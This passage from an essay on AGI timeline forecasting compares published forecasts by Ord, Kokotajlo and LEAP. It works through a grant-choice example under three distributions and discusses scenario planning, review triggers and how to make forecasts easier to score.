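Ord warns against two mistakes in dealing with this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until AGI is almost here and only crude responses are left.

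A wide distribution also makes long projects look better than people who fear early AGI often assume. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He adds that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quicker projects. He thinks the world does too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but that people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take longer to have an effect.

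Forecasters who choose a wide distribution still have to decide how much probability to put on the next few years. Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions are both wide, but Kokotajlo put roughly even odds on the period up to 2030, while Ord gave 20% for the next five years. Disagreement among experts is no reason to prefer either distribution. And if every forecaster moved to the average of everyone else's views, there would soon be no separate views to average. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing their own estimate and then acting on a blend of it and other people's.

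### Planning for several scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to spend less time debating exact probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and AI planners could do the same for any plausible and important scenario that lacks a plan. Governments should also decide what evidence would make them review their assumptions. For example, if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it has automated more than half of AI research, they should reconsider plans that assume AGI is far off.

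The RAND report also warns against tying such thresholds to a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. People argue about what a milestone means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Reaching a threshold should therefore start a review whose outcome isn't decided in advance.

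This is sensible, but a government can hold a review and still do nothing. The triggers also need to be as precise as forecasting questions. A trigger based on the length of projects an AI system can complete needs to specify a success rate, because a system can complete much longer projects if it only has to succeed half the time than if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Outsiders can't see how much AI research the companies have automated, so they couldn't tell whether a trigger based on that had been met.

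Different policies can respond to different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems have shown they can do, and test the systems before release. They would set up programs to help workers in advance, because legislation takes years, and adjust them as job losses appear. They would continue to support research whenever AGI is expected.

Scenario planning doesn't remove the need for probabilities, because money spent on one scenario isn't available for another. Sarma and colleagues write that a country unprepared for early AGI could face dangerous systems without safeguards. They also write that hasty regulation could protect the largest companies from competition and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. They concede that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't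 be ready.

### One grant under three distributions

Suppose a foundation wants to help a country prepare for AGI and can fund one of three equally expensive projects. Short courses for government officials would be worth 10 points by January 2029, scholarships for new specialists 18 points by January 2033, and a new research institute 22 points by January 2037. For simplicity, each project is worth nothing if AGI arrives before its date.

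The points are invented, but the probabilities come from published forecasts. The early forecast is Kokotajlo's, which gives a 28% chance of AGI by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. The wide forecast is Ord's, which gives about 10%, 28% and 44% for the same dates. The late forecast, from LEAP's experts as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives about 4%, 10% and 16% after allowing for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't recognise AGI before 2100. Most of the wide and late figures are straight-line estimates between published values, and the three forecasts define their targets differently.

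The table multiplies each project's points by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by its date.

| Project | Early | Wide | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short courses | **7.2** | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Scholarships | 6.7 | **13.0** | 16.2 |
| Research institute | 5.3 | 12.3 | **18.5** |

The foundation should choose the courses under the early distribution, the scholarships under the wide one and the institute under the late one. If it had planned only for AGI in 2038, the median of Ord's forecast, it would have expected all three projects to finish in time and chosen the institute, overlooking the 44% chance that the institute would be too late.

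The best choice depends on the value of the scholarships as well as the date. If the scholarships were worth 20 points instead of 18, they would narrowly beat the courses even under the early distribution, by 7.4 to 7.2. The foundation might learn more by studying what scholarships achieve than by reading another timeline forecast. It should also find out what other funders are doing, because the best project to add depends on what already exists.

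Some decisions are the same under all three distributions. Suppose the government can hire a small team to test AI systems at a cost of 2 points, and the team's work will be worth 4 points by January 2029, or nothing if AGI arrives before then. The work's expected value is 2.9 points under the early distribution, 3.6 under the wide one and 3.8 under the late one, so the team is worth hiring in every case. Only someone who gives AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving by January 2029 should turn it down, and that threshold would be higher if the work kept some value after AGI arrived. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments of this kind because the ability to evaluate AI is useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

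### Making forecasts easier to judge

People choosing between forecasts in the 2030s could have much better evidence than people have today, if forecasters start preparing it now.

Timeline forecasts need definitions that stay fixed. LEAP's definition of AGI compares AI with how well professionals performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people use AI to do better work. The definition in Cotra's report, which Grilo and Holm give as an example of a clear one, would be harder to judge. It requires AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it everywhere it was profitable. If they don't use it that widely, nobody can observe whether it meets the definition.

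The wording of a question needs the same care. In an early LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to a question about what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. It presented them as the probability of each scenario, and readers found the error. A forecaster who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress" may think it almost certain that most of the panel will choose something else.

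Questions about intermediate milestones would give forecasters a track record before AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that score short-run forecasts strictly while testing new ways to make progress on long-run disputes. The results would be more informative about AGI if forecasters stated in advance how each possible answer would change their predicted arrival date, as Christiano did with the Olympiad.

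Governments would also benefit from forecasts of how their choices would affect the outcome, such as how much a limit on chip exports would delay AGI. AI systems could answer thousands of these questions cheaply, but about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that such systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the institute is now testing whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Unlike with export controls, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

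Forecasters should record their full probability distributions in advance and answer the same questions again later. LEAP has begun to do this. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the same people answered both times, the rise can't be due to new panelists with higher expectations.

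Someone other than the forecaster should record and score the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose progress they predict. They also want separate teams to rebuild the main timeline models and look for the conditions under which the models fail. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify LEAP's most accurate panellists and examine their views on other subjects. If it names them before the next set of questions resolves, as the Good Judgment Project did with its superforecasters, their later scores will show how much of their early success was luck.
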